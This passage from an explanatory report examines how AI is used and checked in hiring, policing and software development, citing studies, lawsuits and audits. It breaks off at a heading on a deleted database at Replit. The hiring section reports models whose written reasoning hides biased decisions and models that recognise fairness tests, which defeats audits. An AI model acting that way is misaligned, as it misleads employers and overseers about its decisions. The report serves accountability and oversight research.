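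These tests used short, simple instructions, which may make models look fairer than they are. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found little bias in several leading models with simple prompts that warned against discrimination. When realistic details were added, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates of up to 12% appeared, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave neutral explanations for biased decisions, so an employer would not have found the bias by reading it.

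A model may also detect that it is being tested. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports on 40,726 requests to five current models about hiring, lending and medical triage. When a request contained the same application under four names, the models gave all four the same rank. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. An employer who ran this test would learn almost nothing from the perfect result.

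Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also varied the quality of the applications to disguise the comparison. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a reliable difference. Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by about a tenth of a place, an effect at least as large as that of race. These results are reassuring about the newest models, but the prompts were minimal, so they don't rule out the larger gaps that Karvonen and Marks found with realistic instructions.

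A system may also treat groups equally in one task but not in another. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of 2,484 CVs and asked five mostly older models to estimate a suitable salary. The estimates for male versions were on average 1–3% higher. Some of the gap came from wording the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Where names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. An employer that tested only its shortlists would miss this difference in salary estimates.

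The direction of bias therefore depends on the model, the instructions and the task. If a vendor found no bias in last year's version, that is weak evidence about this year's, and an employer can change the result by adding a paragraph about its culture to the instructions. New York City requires bias audits for some hiring tools, but a yearly audit won't detect a change that an employer makes the following week.

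### Can the software find the better candidate?

Fairness tests don't show whether a model can recognise a good application. To test this, Castleman and colleagues collected 186 job descriptions and used AI to write pairs of CVs in which one candidate had everything the other had, plus one to three further relevant qualifications. They asked nine models to pick the better candidate or decline to choose. The ranges below cover two sets of CVs, each written by a different AI model.

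| Model | Correct with one extra qualification | Correct with three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Guessing would be right half the time. Scores fell by an average of nine percentage points on real CVs, which are messier. Newer models probably do better, but an employer that chose a small model to save money in 2025 could have got results close to chance when candidates were similar.

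The harm from these errors depends on the employer's settings. Most of the models usually erred by selecting neither candidate, and rarely picked the weaker one. If a person then compares the two CVs, the error adds a few minutes of work. But many systems have to rank every candidate, so the model must pick one, and the other may be rejected arbitrarily.

A CV's presentation can also affect the decision. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested small open models by changing the wording and layout of CVs but not the evidence of competence. One model reversed 29.6% of its choices between pairs of candidates, and another reversed 41.4%. An employer could run this test on its own software with a few dozen old applications. It wouldn't need to know how anyone performed in the job, because the decision should stay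 the same when only the presentation changes.

### An experiment with AI interviewers

The best evidence in favour of AI in hiring comes from a company that tested it on its own applicants. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits staff for other companies. About 70,000 people had applied for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned those who passed an initial screening to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent said at the start that it was an AI.

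In every group, human recruiters reviewed the interview and a standardised test, then decided whether to make an offer. In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received an offer, compared with 8.70% in the human group, a difference of about ten offers per 1,000 applicants. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

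Among people who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to be in the job a month later, which suggests that recruiters had not made the extra offers by lowering their standards. In a 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired, although Zhao and Wei note that performance records existed for only some of them. Consistency may be one reason for the better results. The AI covered more of the required topics on average, and applicants' answers contained more of the features that predict an offer after a human interview.

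Given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI interviewer. Of those interviewed by the AI, 3.3% reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a person. However, 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of interviews had technical problems. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters also took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, which reduces the saving.

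PSG let the AI lead the conversation with a lot of freedom but gave it no part in the hiring decision, and it measured the results before relying on the AI. Jabarian, who became an unpaid adviser to PSG after the study, says in Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* that the company now uses randomised tests when it introduces its own AI. PSG also had a commercial reason to be careful, because it judges its recruitment by whether new hires start work and stay for a month. The experiment provides no evidence about software that rejects people by itself, or about applicants who failed the initial screening.

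Other AI interviews may discourage far more people. *Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments on real vacancies in which only about a quarter of the applicants invited to a 30–40 minute AI interview completed it. Those who did may have wanted the job more, but an employer that requires such an interview could lose good candidates without rejecting them.

### Suing the vendor

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that its screening tools discriminated against him and blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). His complaint says that one rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests that no person had read the application, but a simple rule set by the employer, such as a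 required licence, could also have caused the rejection. Workday denies discriminating.

Workday was not the employer, but in July 2024 the federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent, because they had handed part of their hiring decisions to its software. In May 2025, she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim. In June 2026, she refused to dismiss further claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The case now includes allegations of disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil-rights laws did not apply, which the judge called "odd" (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang,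 Judge Says*). None of these rulings establishes that the software discriminated against anyone.

Making vendors liable could make testing worthwhile where no single employer would pay for it. Suppose a thorough test costs $200,000 and would save each of a vendor's 500 customers $5,000 in legal claims. No customer would spend $200,000 to save $5,000. If the vendor were liable for those claims instead, the test would save it $2.5 million. The vendor also has the model and the records from all its customers, so it could test the software better than any of them could.

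There is no clear public sign yet that the Workday case has changed vendors' products or contracts. Contracts are usually private, and vendors may respond by requiring customers to cover the vendors' legal costs, which would shift the loss without reducing it. The job site Indeed did recently pause a mode in one product that sent job applications without the user's approval. But that product serves job seekers, and Zhao and Wei report that Indeed attributed the change to feedback.

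In January 2026, two job seekers sued the hiring software company Eightfold in California, arguing that its assessments are consumer reports, the legal category that includes credit reports. If the courts agree, applicants could gain the right to see these assessments and dispute mistakes in them, which would reveal some wrongful rejections.

### Why Amazon dropped its own tool

Amazon abandoned a hiring tool without being sued over it. In 2018, Reuters reported that the company had built software to rate CVs and trained it on ten years of applications, most of them from men. The software learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Amazon's engineers corrected for the terms they had found, but couldn't be sure that the software wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017, more than a year before the report.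 Recruiters had looked at the ratings but, according to Reuters, had never relied on them alone.

Few employers could have done the same. Amazon had built the model, so its engineers could examine the training data and see which words lowered a score, whereas a company that buys its software usually sees only the ratings. The severity of the mistakes may not have been Amazon's only reason for abandoning the software. Reuters also reported that it often recommended unqualified people, with almost random results, so Amazon lost very little by dropping it.

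## Do police treat AI matches and alerts with the care an arrest demands?

A wrongful arrest can put an innocent person in jail for months and lead them to lose their job or home. It also hinders police, because the real offender stays free while they pursue someone else, but the person arrested suffers most of the harm. If police deployed AI proportionately, they would check its output most carefully before an arrest. The clearest evidence on whether they do comes from face recognition. Police also use AI to detect gunfire, predict where crimes will happen and draft reports.

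### How a face search works

A face search starts with a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. The software gives every photo in a database, such as a collection of police mugshots, a score for how similar it is to that face, then returns a ranked list of the closest matches. Without a minimum score, the list will nearly always include somebody, even if the person in the picture isn't in the database. Police can set this minimum, called a match threshold. A higher threshold keeps more innocent people off the list, but also more of the people police are looking for.

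The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measures this trade-off for the software in Britain's Police National Database. The laboratory searched about 180,000 photos for matches to pictures of 401 volunteers, who were extras, actors and police cadets.

| Match threshold | Right person found, if in the database | False match, if not in the database | The same, for Black women | The same, for white women |
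|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

The false-match rates apply to a database of 180,000 photos. The real one holds about 19 million, and each extra photo is another chance of finding a lookalike. Suppose police run 1,000 searches at a threshold of 0.85, and the offender is in the database in 300 of them. The software finds the offender in about 292 of the 300. In the other 700 searches, a database of 180,000 photos would produce one or two false matches. A database of 19 million photos is 106 times as large, which raises the probability of at least one false match in a search from 0.2% to about 19%. About 133 of the 700 searches would then return only innocent people, nearly a third of all the searches that return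 a match.

This calculation assumes that every photo is equally likely to cause a false match. In the test, errors were concentrated in certain groups, so the real total would probably be lower, but those groups would suffer most of the false matches. The test photos were also mostly sharp, although the lighting varied. The right person is harder to find from a blurred security camera image.

### What police gain

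Face searches do help solve serious crimes. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a British government guide, describes a woman who reported that a stranger had tried to attack her after she got off a bus. Facial recognition software matched security footage to a custody photo that was 14 years old, and police arrested the man within 48 hours. He is now serving a life sentence. Without the software, an officer would have had little chance of finding that photo among millions.

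Live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, has better figures. POST, the British Parliament's research service, reports that London's Metropolitan Police received 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct, and that the alerts led to 962 arrests. It puts the false-positive rate at 0.0003% of all faces scanned. For someone police stop because of an alert, the more relevant figure is the share of alerts that were wrong, about 0.5%.

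A false live alert also tends to do less harm, because officers can check the person's identity on the spot. One man who is suing the Metropolitan Police says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. That is unpleasant, but far less severe than an arrest on a warrant from a distant state. But the benefit per scan is small. According to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026), 1.7 million scans in London led to 44 arrests in the first four months of 2026.

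For searches of stored pictures, nobody can compare the benefits with the errors. British police ran 291,341 such searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to inspectors' figures in *Facial recognition technology* (2026) by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. These figures don't show how many of the matches were correct. The United States has no national count of searches, so nobody can tell whether sixteen known mistakes is a low rate or a worrying one. Police there often don't tell defendants that they used the software, according to a *Washington Post* investigation summarised in the AI Incident Database, so some wrongful arrests may never come to light.

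### Arrests without other evidence

Most American police departments that use face recognition require officers to treat a match only as a lead and to find other evidence before making an arrest. In January 2025, the *Washington Post* published a review of 23 departments with detailed records. According to the text in the AI Incident Database, 15 of them, in 12 states, had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases, this broke the department's own rules. One officer described an unconfirmed result in a report as a "100% match".

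The review counts departments, not arrests, so a force that broke its rule once in hundreds of cases counts the same as one that ignored it every week. It also covers only departments that kept good records, and the others may be more or less careful. The reporters' own summary, the Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*, reports "zero scientific testing" of the tools' reliability. That claim is too strong for the algorithms, which laboratories do test. But tests like the British one measure how the software performs on clear photos, not what investigators do with the results.

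By spring 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents several of the victims, had counted 14 wrongful arrests involving AI in the US. Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists the people arrested and what police overlooked. A simple check would have prevented many of the arrests.

| Person arrested | What should have raised doubts |
|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey, 2019 | Results of DNA and fingerprint tests were still to come |
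| Michael Oliver, Detroit, 2019 | His arms were covered in tattoos |
| Kimberlee Williams, Oklahoma, 2021 | Social media posts placed her in Oklahoma, not Maryland |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | She was eight months pregnant |
| Trevis Williams, New York, 2025 | He was eight inches taller than the suspect and 70 pounds heavier |

At least two more cases have since become public. The ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* mentions a North Carolina man who spent three months in jail after a false match in Jacksonville and lost his job, his home and custody of his children. In the other case, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a forged cheque. That makes at least 16 cases, although the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) gives at least nine as of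 March 2026.

In Kimberlee Williams's case, police didn't run the search. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to a national email list, and someone on it replied with her name. Detectives compared the picture with a photo of Williams, thought they looked alike and obtained warrants, and she spent six months in jail.

Officers in these cases often did a second check, but it wasn't independent of the first. In at least seven cases, they showed a witness a photo line-up that included the matched person. Software had picked that person, from perhaps millions, because they looked like the offender, while the other people in the line-up didn't share that resemblance. The witness was therefore likely to choose the same person even if the match was wrong. An alibi, a fingerprint or phone records would have been a better test, because they don't depend on what the person looks like.

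Police sometimes dispute that they skipped the checks. Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Police in Fargo said they had taken "additional investigative steps independent of AI", according to The Daily Record (2026). But Vagle (2026) points out in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that an investigation before the arrest would easily have found proof that she was in Tennessee at the time. Even if checking had cost $1,000, that would have been little compared with the five months she lost or the $10 million for which she is now suing.

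### Britain's stricter threshold

The British police had a chance to reduce false matches for everyone by changing a setting. In *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Jones (2026) dates the first draft findings of bias in the national database's software to March 2024. Police chiefs learned of them in September. The software was more likely to suggest wrong matches when the picture showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. In December 2025, Wilding and Boffey revealed that police forces had lobbied to use the biased software (*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*).

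The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision a month later. The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold had reduced the bias, but said the change had damaged "operational effectiveness".

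The Home Office reports 25,000 searches a month. At that rate, the change would have reduced the number returning a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500 a month. It is unclear how much useful information the police lost. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the share of people found from 99% to 92%. The much larger fall in real use could mean that most of the missing matches were wrong, or that blurred pictures of the right person no longer scored highly enough. Investigators could have followed up a sample of the missing matches to find out, but no such test appears in the published accounts. The forces noticed the leads they lost, but other people bore the harm from false matches.

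The Home Office and the council refused to say which threshold they now use. However, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that, at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. That rate fits a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The Home Office says in its defence that a trained operator and an investigator review every possible match and always look for other evidence before acting.

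The inspectors' findings weaken this defence. They reported in November 2026 that some investigators didn't know a match was intelligence rather than evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*'s coverage. They also found that some did too little to confirm a match before acting on it, which led to inappropriate action in a small number of cases. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reports that a year earlier the same inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and never close an investigation without one.

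As of November 2025, British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. Two months later, Thames Valley Police arrested a man called Choudhury for a burglary 100 miles away. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that officers took him into custody even though he offered evidence that he had been in Southampton for work that day.

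Outside monitoring was also weak. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator whose job includes checking how police use such systems, learned of the bias only in late 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite regular meetings. The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm that it says can run without significant bias, and in November 2026 it announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Essex Police did not wait for these changes and paused live face recognition after a study found that its cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people, as Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study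 finds racial bias*.

### Gunshots and predicted crimes

Cities can at least count how often police find anything after a gunshot detection alert. ShotSpotter, the best-known system, uses microphones placed around a neighbourhood. Software picks out bangs that may be gunfire and estimates where they came from, and the vendor's staff listen to the recording before alerting the police. A false alarm wastes time and can send officers into a street expecting to meet an armed person. In January 2024, Chicago officers answering an alert fired at but missed a boy who had been setting off fireworks.

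Chicago's Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts over 17 months in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). Police recorded evidence of a gun crime in 9.1% of them. Some officers also treated frequent alerts in an area as a reason to be more suspicious of the people there, so a false alarm could affect someone who wasn't present when it happened. New York City's comptroller (2024) audited 940 alerts from June 2023. Police confirmed a shooting in 13%, and officers spent 427 hours on the rest.

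The vendor, now called SoundThinking, claims 97% accuracy. Both kinds of figure could be roughly right. Someone can fire a gun and leave no casing, victim or witness, so an alert without evidence isn't necessarily false. But the vendor's figure depends on police reporting the system's mistakes, and officers who find an empty street can't tell whether there was a shot. A fair test would involve firing blanks and setting off fireworks at times and places unknown to the vendor, then counting missed shots and false alerts.

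Chicago switched the system off in September 2024 because its mayor had promised to, although most of the city council wanted to keep it. New York kept it despite the audit. San Antonio dropped it in 2017, mainly because it produced few arrests for its cost.

Software that predicts where crimes will happen has done badly in similar checks. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (Sankin and Mattu, 2023), an investigation by The Markup, compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes reported in 2018. Each prediction named a type of crime, a small area and a police shift. Fewer than 100 predictions (less than 0.5%) were right. The reporters used only predictions for places that police hadn't patrolled, so patrols can't have prevented the predicted crimes.

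Even useful software could have a low success rate, because a robbery is unlikely in any one small area during any one shift, so it should be compared with other methods. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) found that an earlier version of the software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did in trials in Los Angeles and Kent. Several of the researchers had a financial interest in the company that sold the software. Software can predict twice as much crime as an analyst and still be wrong almost every time, so its predictions are a poor reason to stop anybody.

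Plainfield's police said they dropped the software because they had hardly used its predictions. Los Angeles ended its programme in 2020, citing the cost, a year after an internal audit failed to establish whether it worked. Santa Cruz in California, one of the first cities to try the software, banned it in 2020 over concerns about racial bias. Of the three, only Santa Cruz cited harm to residents as its main reason.

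### Reports drafted by software

A mistake in a police report can lead to a wrongful charge, and months later the officer may remember the report better than the event. In 2024 Axon, which makes police body cameras, introduced Draft One, a tool that uses a large language model to draft reports from camera audio. The officer must edit and approve each draft.

Axon advertised that its report-writing software cut writing time by 82% at a police department in Colorado. *No Man's Hand* (Adams and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial of 85 officers and 755 reports in Manchester, New Hampshire, found that officers with the software took about as long as those without it. Those with it may have spent the time they saved on corrections, which would be reassuring, but the trial didn't measure that. It was also small and tested an early version.

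Some police forces have limited the use of AI to write reports according to the stakes. The Associated Press reported in *Police officers are starting to use AI chatbots to write crime reports* (2024) that Oklahoma City, on the advice of prosecutors, allowed it only for minor incidents without an arrest. In Lafayette, Indiana, officers could use it for any kind of case. Both cities used the same product and faced the same possible errors, so the difference came from the people in charge. In Washington State, the prosecutor for King County, which includes Seattle, told police in 2024 that the office would not accept reports written with AI.

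During a test of AI-drafted police reports in Heber City, Utah, one draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. An error that absurd can be harmless because it is obvious, but a wrong name or an invented threat would be much harder to notice.

A defence lawyer needs to compare the AI draft of a police report with the final version to find out whether the software or the officer introduced an error. EFF reported in *Axon's Draft One is Designed to Defy Transparency* (2025) that the software didn't keep the drafts, and that an Axon manager had said this was deliberate, to spare customers "disclosure headaches". Without the draft, nobody can check the claim of an officer who blames the software for a false report.

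Since 2025, Utah has required police to disclose any use of generative AI in a report and to certify that they have checked the report. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires them to keep the first draft for as long as the final report. The California rule does more to encourage caution, because it preserves evidence when an officer approves a draft without reading it.

### What Detroit changed

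Detroit's police made three of the 14 wrongful arrests on the ACLU's list, so the city is a test of whether liability makes police more careful. Its officers knew the software was unreliable. In 2020, the police chief said the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if they relied on it alone. By then, the department limited face searches to serious crimes and treated a match as only a lead. This limit reduces the number of searches, but it also means that a false match exposes someone to a more serious charge.

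Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft he didn't commit, and he sued the city in 2021. In February 2023, while the lawsuit was still in progress, officers arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking after another false match and a photo line-up. They could claim to have followed the rule requiring further evidence beyond a match, since the line-up counted as such evidence.

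The city settled with Williams in June 2024. It paid him $300,000, which is very little for a large police department, but it accepted new rules that a court can enforce for four years. Officers can no longer ask for an arrest warrant based only on a match and a line-up, and they need independent evidence before they can put a matched person in a line-up. The department also had to train its officers and review old cases in which face recognition had led to a warrant. The rules target the mistake that led to Woodruff's arrest and to several arrests in other cities.

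Detroit police have made no publicly known wrongful arrests since the settlement, which is encouraging but doesn't yet prove that the rules work. At the earlier rate of three in 43 months, we would expect about two in the 29 months since the settlement, with a 13% chance of none. Such cases can also take years to emerge. Kimberlee Williams's arrest in 2021 became widely known only in 2026.

Elsewhere, liability is shifting towards individual officers. American officials usually have "qualified immunity", which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to grant it, at this stage, to the detective in Osorio's case. The judge ruled that police may not arrest someone on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*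 (2026). In Reno, by contrast, the city's liability for a similar arrest depends on how it trained its officers, according to Burt's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (2026).

Police have also changed their rules without a court order. Fargo-area police revised their AI policies after Lipps's case made national news, months before she sued. Indiana has put a rule like Detroit's into state law, and more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using face recognition.

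## Do software teams give AI less freedom where a fault does more damage?

Software developers can undo many mistakes within minutes, so a team can readily give AI a lot of freedom where errors are easy to find and reverse, and restrict it where they aren't. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, reports in *AI in engineering* that almost all developers used AI by the second quarter of 2026, and that it wrote more than half of the code that teams accepted. The autonomy a team gives AI and its testing and monitoring are therefore now better guides to its caution than whether it uses AI at all.

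### When software errors are cheap

Three common practices limit the damage that a faulty piece of code can do:

1. Automated testing. Developers write small programs that run the code and compare the results with the right answers. A computer can repeat thousands of these tests after every change.
2. Staged release. The company gives a new version to a small share of users first and watches for problems.
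3. Rollback. The team keeps every earlier version of the code and can switch back to one that worked.

Releasing a new version to a small share of users first reduces *L*, the loss per error in the expected-cost rule, so a company can sensibly manage with less human review even if the AI is no more accurate. Suppose a fault costs each affected user $2 an hour, and a company with a million users takes an hour to notice and reverse it. The loss is $2 million if everyone has the new version, but $20,000 if only 1% do, a reduction of 99%.

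Restoring an earlier version of a program doesn't undo all the damage a fault has done. It doesn't bring back customer records that the new version deleted, so the company needs a separate backup. A program with a security hole may pass every test, because it works normally until someone attacks it, and closing the hole doesn't retrieve stolen data. Restoring the old version may end an outage, but an online shop won't recover all the sales it lost in the meantime. Faults also differ in how much of the harm falls on the company. The shop bears much of the loss from its own outage, while the theft of personal data mainly harms its customers.

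### What Microsoft's developers would allow

In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues asked professional developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. They used 1,535 answers from 448 people. Three AI models sorted the answers by the highest level of autonomy each person would accept, and two researchers who checked a sample by hand largely agreed with them. The scale has five levels:

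1. AI has no role.
2. AI makes suggestions, and the developer does the work.
3. AI does the work, but it takes effect only after the developer approves it.
4. AI decides and acts, and the developer can veto the result.
5. AI decides and acts with little or no human involvement.

In 74% of the answers, the limit was level 3 or lower, so a person would still approve everything. The limit was level 4 in 10% of the answers and level 5 in 16%. It depended on the kind of work.

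| Kind of work | Odds of accepting more autonomy, compared with development | Median limit |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and risk (testing, code review, security) | 1.67 | Level 3 |
| Development (coding, fixing bugs) | 1 | Level 3 |
| Infrastructure and operations (releases, live systems) | 0.79 (not statistically significant) | Level 3 |
| Design and planning | 0.42 | Level 2 |
| Mentoring, learning and communication | 0.33 | Level 2 |

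If respondents accepted a certain level of autonomy in half of their answers about development, they would accept it in about 30% of those about design (an odds ratio of 0.42) and about 63% of those about quality and risk (an odds ratio of 1.67).

The result for design fits the idea that teams give AI less freedom where mistakes do more damage, since developers described design mistakes as serious and hard to reverse. The higher figure for quality and risk may also be reasonable, because an AI tool that writes extra tests adds a safeguard and a useless test does little harm. But the category also includes security, where a missed vulnerability can do serious damage. Developers set about the same limit for infrastructure as for ordinary coding, although one wrong infrastructure command can delete a database or take a service offline. They were most protective of mentoring and communication,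 although a mistake there is unlikely to crash a system.

The survey had no question about how much harm an error would do. The closest questions were about how valuable a task was (how much it mattered to the project and to the developer's own goals) and how accountable the developer felt for the outcome. Neither predicted how much autonomy developers gave AI overall. Accountability mattered only for whether developers let AI do more than make suggestions. An increase of one standard deviation in accountability multiplied the odds that they let it produce work by 0.82, but had no clear effect on whether they insisted on approving that work afterwards.

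Personal factors were better predictors. Developers accepted less AI autonomy for tasks that they enjoyed and saw as part of who they were, and more if they had experience with AI or were comfortable with risk. They were also more willing to let AI act without their approval on demanding tasks (odds ratio 1.20). One accepted full automation because there was "simply too much work to do". Everything that Choudhuri and colleagues measured, including the kind of work, explained about 7% of the variation in the answers. Adding consistent differences between individuals raised this to 49%. If a company leaves the decision to its developers, one may require strict approval for a dangerous task that another lets AI do without any.

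These are stated preferences at one company, and the same people may act differently in practice. The researchers invited 8,000 developers, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond. The researchers also suspect that Microsoft's enthusiasm for AI made its staff more willing to give AI autonomy than developers elsewhere.

### Who reviews the code?

Public software projects provide better evidence of behaviour. A developer or an AI agent proposes a change in a "pull request", which other people can discuss before someone merges it into the shared code. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found that an agent was recorded as the approver of only 54 merged changes, or 0.24% of the total, and a person had already reviewed 33 of these. Most coding agents don't offer to merge their own work by default, so this may not reflect deliberate caution.

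According to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), the same account submitted and merged 77.5% of the accepted changes from agents, compared with 57.6% of those from people. A developer who asks an agent for a change and then accepts it provides some human control, but nobody independent has checked the change.

Whether AI-written changes get less review depends on what counts as a review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71% of AI agents' changes had a recorded review, a slightly higher share than for people's changes in the same projects. But AI agents were the only reviewers for 58% of those reviewed changes, so a person helped review only about 30% of all the agents' changes. The true share may be higher, since people can read code without leaving a comment.

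*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) comes closest to testing whether teams give AI less freedom where a fault does more damage. It covers changes that affect both an application and the infrastructure it runs on. A fault in such a change can take down the whole service, yet the odds of human review were 64% lower for agents' changes than for people's, after allowing for the size of the change, the popularity of the project and whether the change included tests. Of the agents' changes that went through without any outside comment or review, half did so within about 30 minutes.

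Among contributors without special privileges, people's changes got an outside review 82.7% of the time and agents' changes 63.6%. This suggests the gap exists not only because trusted senior developers, who would have skipped review anyway, use agents. Many public projects are hobbies or experiments, so an unreviewed change may put nobody at risk. The figures would be more informative if they separated these projects from software that hospitals or banks depend on.

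Human reviewers seem to put more effort into AI-written code when they discuss it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments about AI-written code than about human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect greater care, or code that is harder to understand. By contrast, at least 85% of the reviews that AI agents started ended after the first comment.

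Companies also seem reluctant to put AI inside the automated process that builds, tests and releases their software. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Nearly half of the organisations used AI for some task connected with this process, such as finding out why a build had failed, but only 8% ran it as a step within a build or test. The low figure may not reflect caution, because the organisations that used no AI for this work gave other reasons, including low priority, privacy, cost and satisfaction with what they already had.

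### Does AI-written code cause more faults?

Lighter review would be less of a concern if AI wrote better code than people do. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five AI agents with 4,027 from people, and followed the merged ones for 90 days. Project teams later reversed 11.5% of people's changes. The agents' rates ranged from 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex to 14.5% for Devin, with the other three close to the human rate. About 2.9% of the agents' changes contained a pattern that often indicates a security problem, such as a password written into the code, compared with 4.6% of people's.

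These results contradict the idea that AI-written code is always worse. But the people using the agents may have given them easier tasks, and all the changes date from before August 2025. Each reversed change also counts the same in the reversal rate, whether it misspelt a button or deleted a database, so the rate doesn't show whether agents made fewer seriously damaging errors.

Newer data from companies are much less favourable. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* gives 2026 figures from the work records of 22,000 developers. Bugs per developer had risen by 54% and incidents per merged change by 243%. Median time in review had risen by 441%, and 31% more changes were merging without review. Faros AI sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it benefits if companies worry about these numbers. The rise in incidents may have other causes, such as larger changes or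 better reporting.

Even if AI writes code as well as people do, producing more code can increase the total harm. A team that merges 1,000 changes a month, 1% of which lead to an incident, can expect 10 incidents a month. If AI doubles the number of changes and the incident rate stays the same, the team can expect 20. If the rate also rises by as much as Faros AI reports, the team can expect about 69.

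InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify responded to the growth in code changes by revising its testing, monitoring and capacity to roll changes back. Google Cloud's 2025 research on software teams suggests that this was sensible. It found that teams using more AI had less stable releases. Google Cloud argues that more changes lead to instability unless a team has strong automated tests, mature version control and fast feedback.

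The long waits in Faros AI's data give reason to expect more skipped reviews, as happens when reviewers are overloaded in the *Queue & AI* model. JetBrains' respondents also said that the volume of AI-generated changes slowed their reviews and made reliability hard to judge. This pressure doesn't depend on how serious an error would be, so a team short of time may neglect changes to its payment system as well as to its help page.

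### The deleted database at Replit

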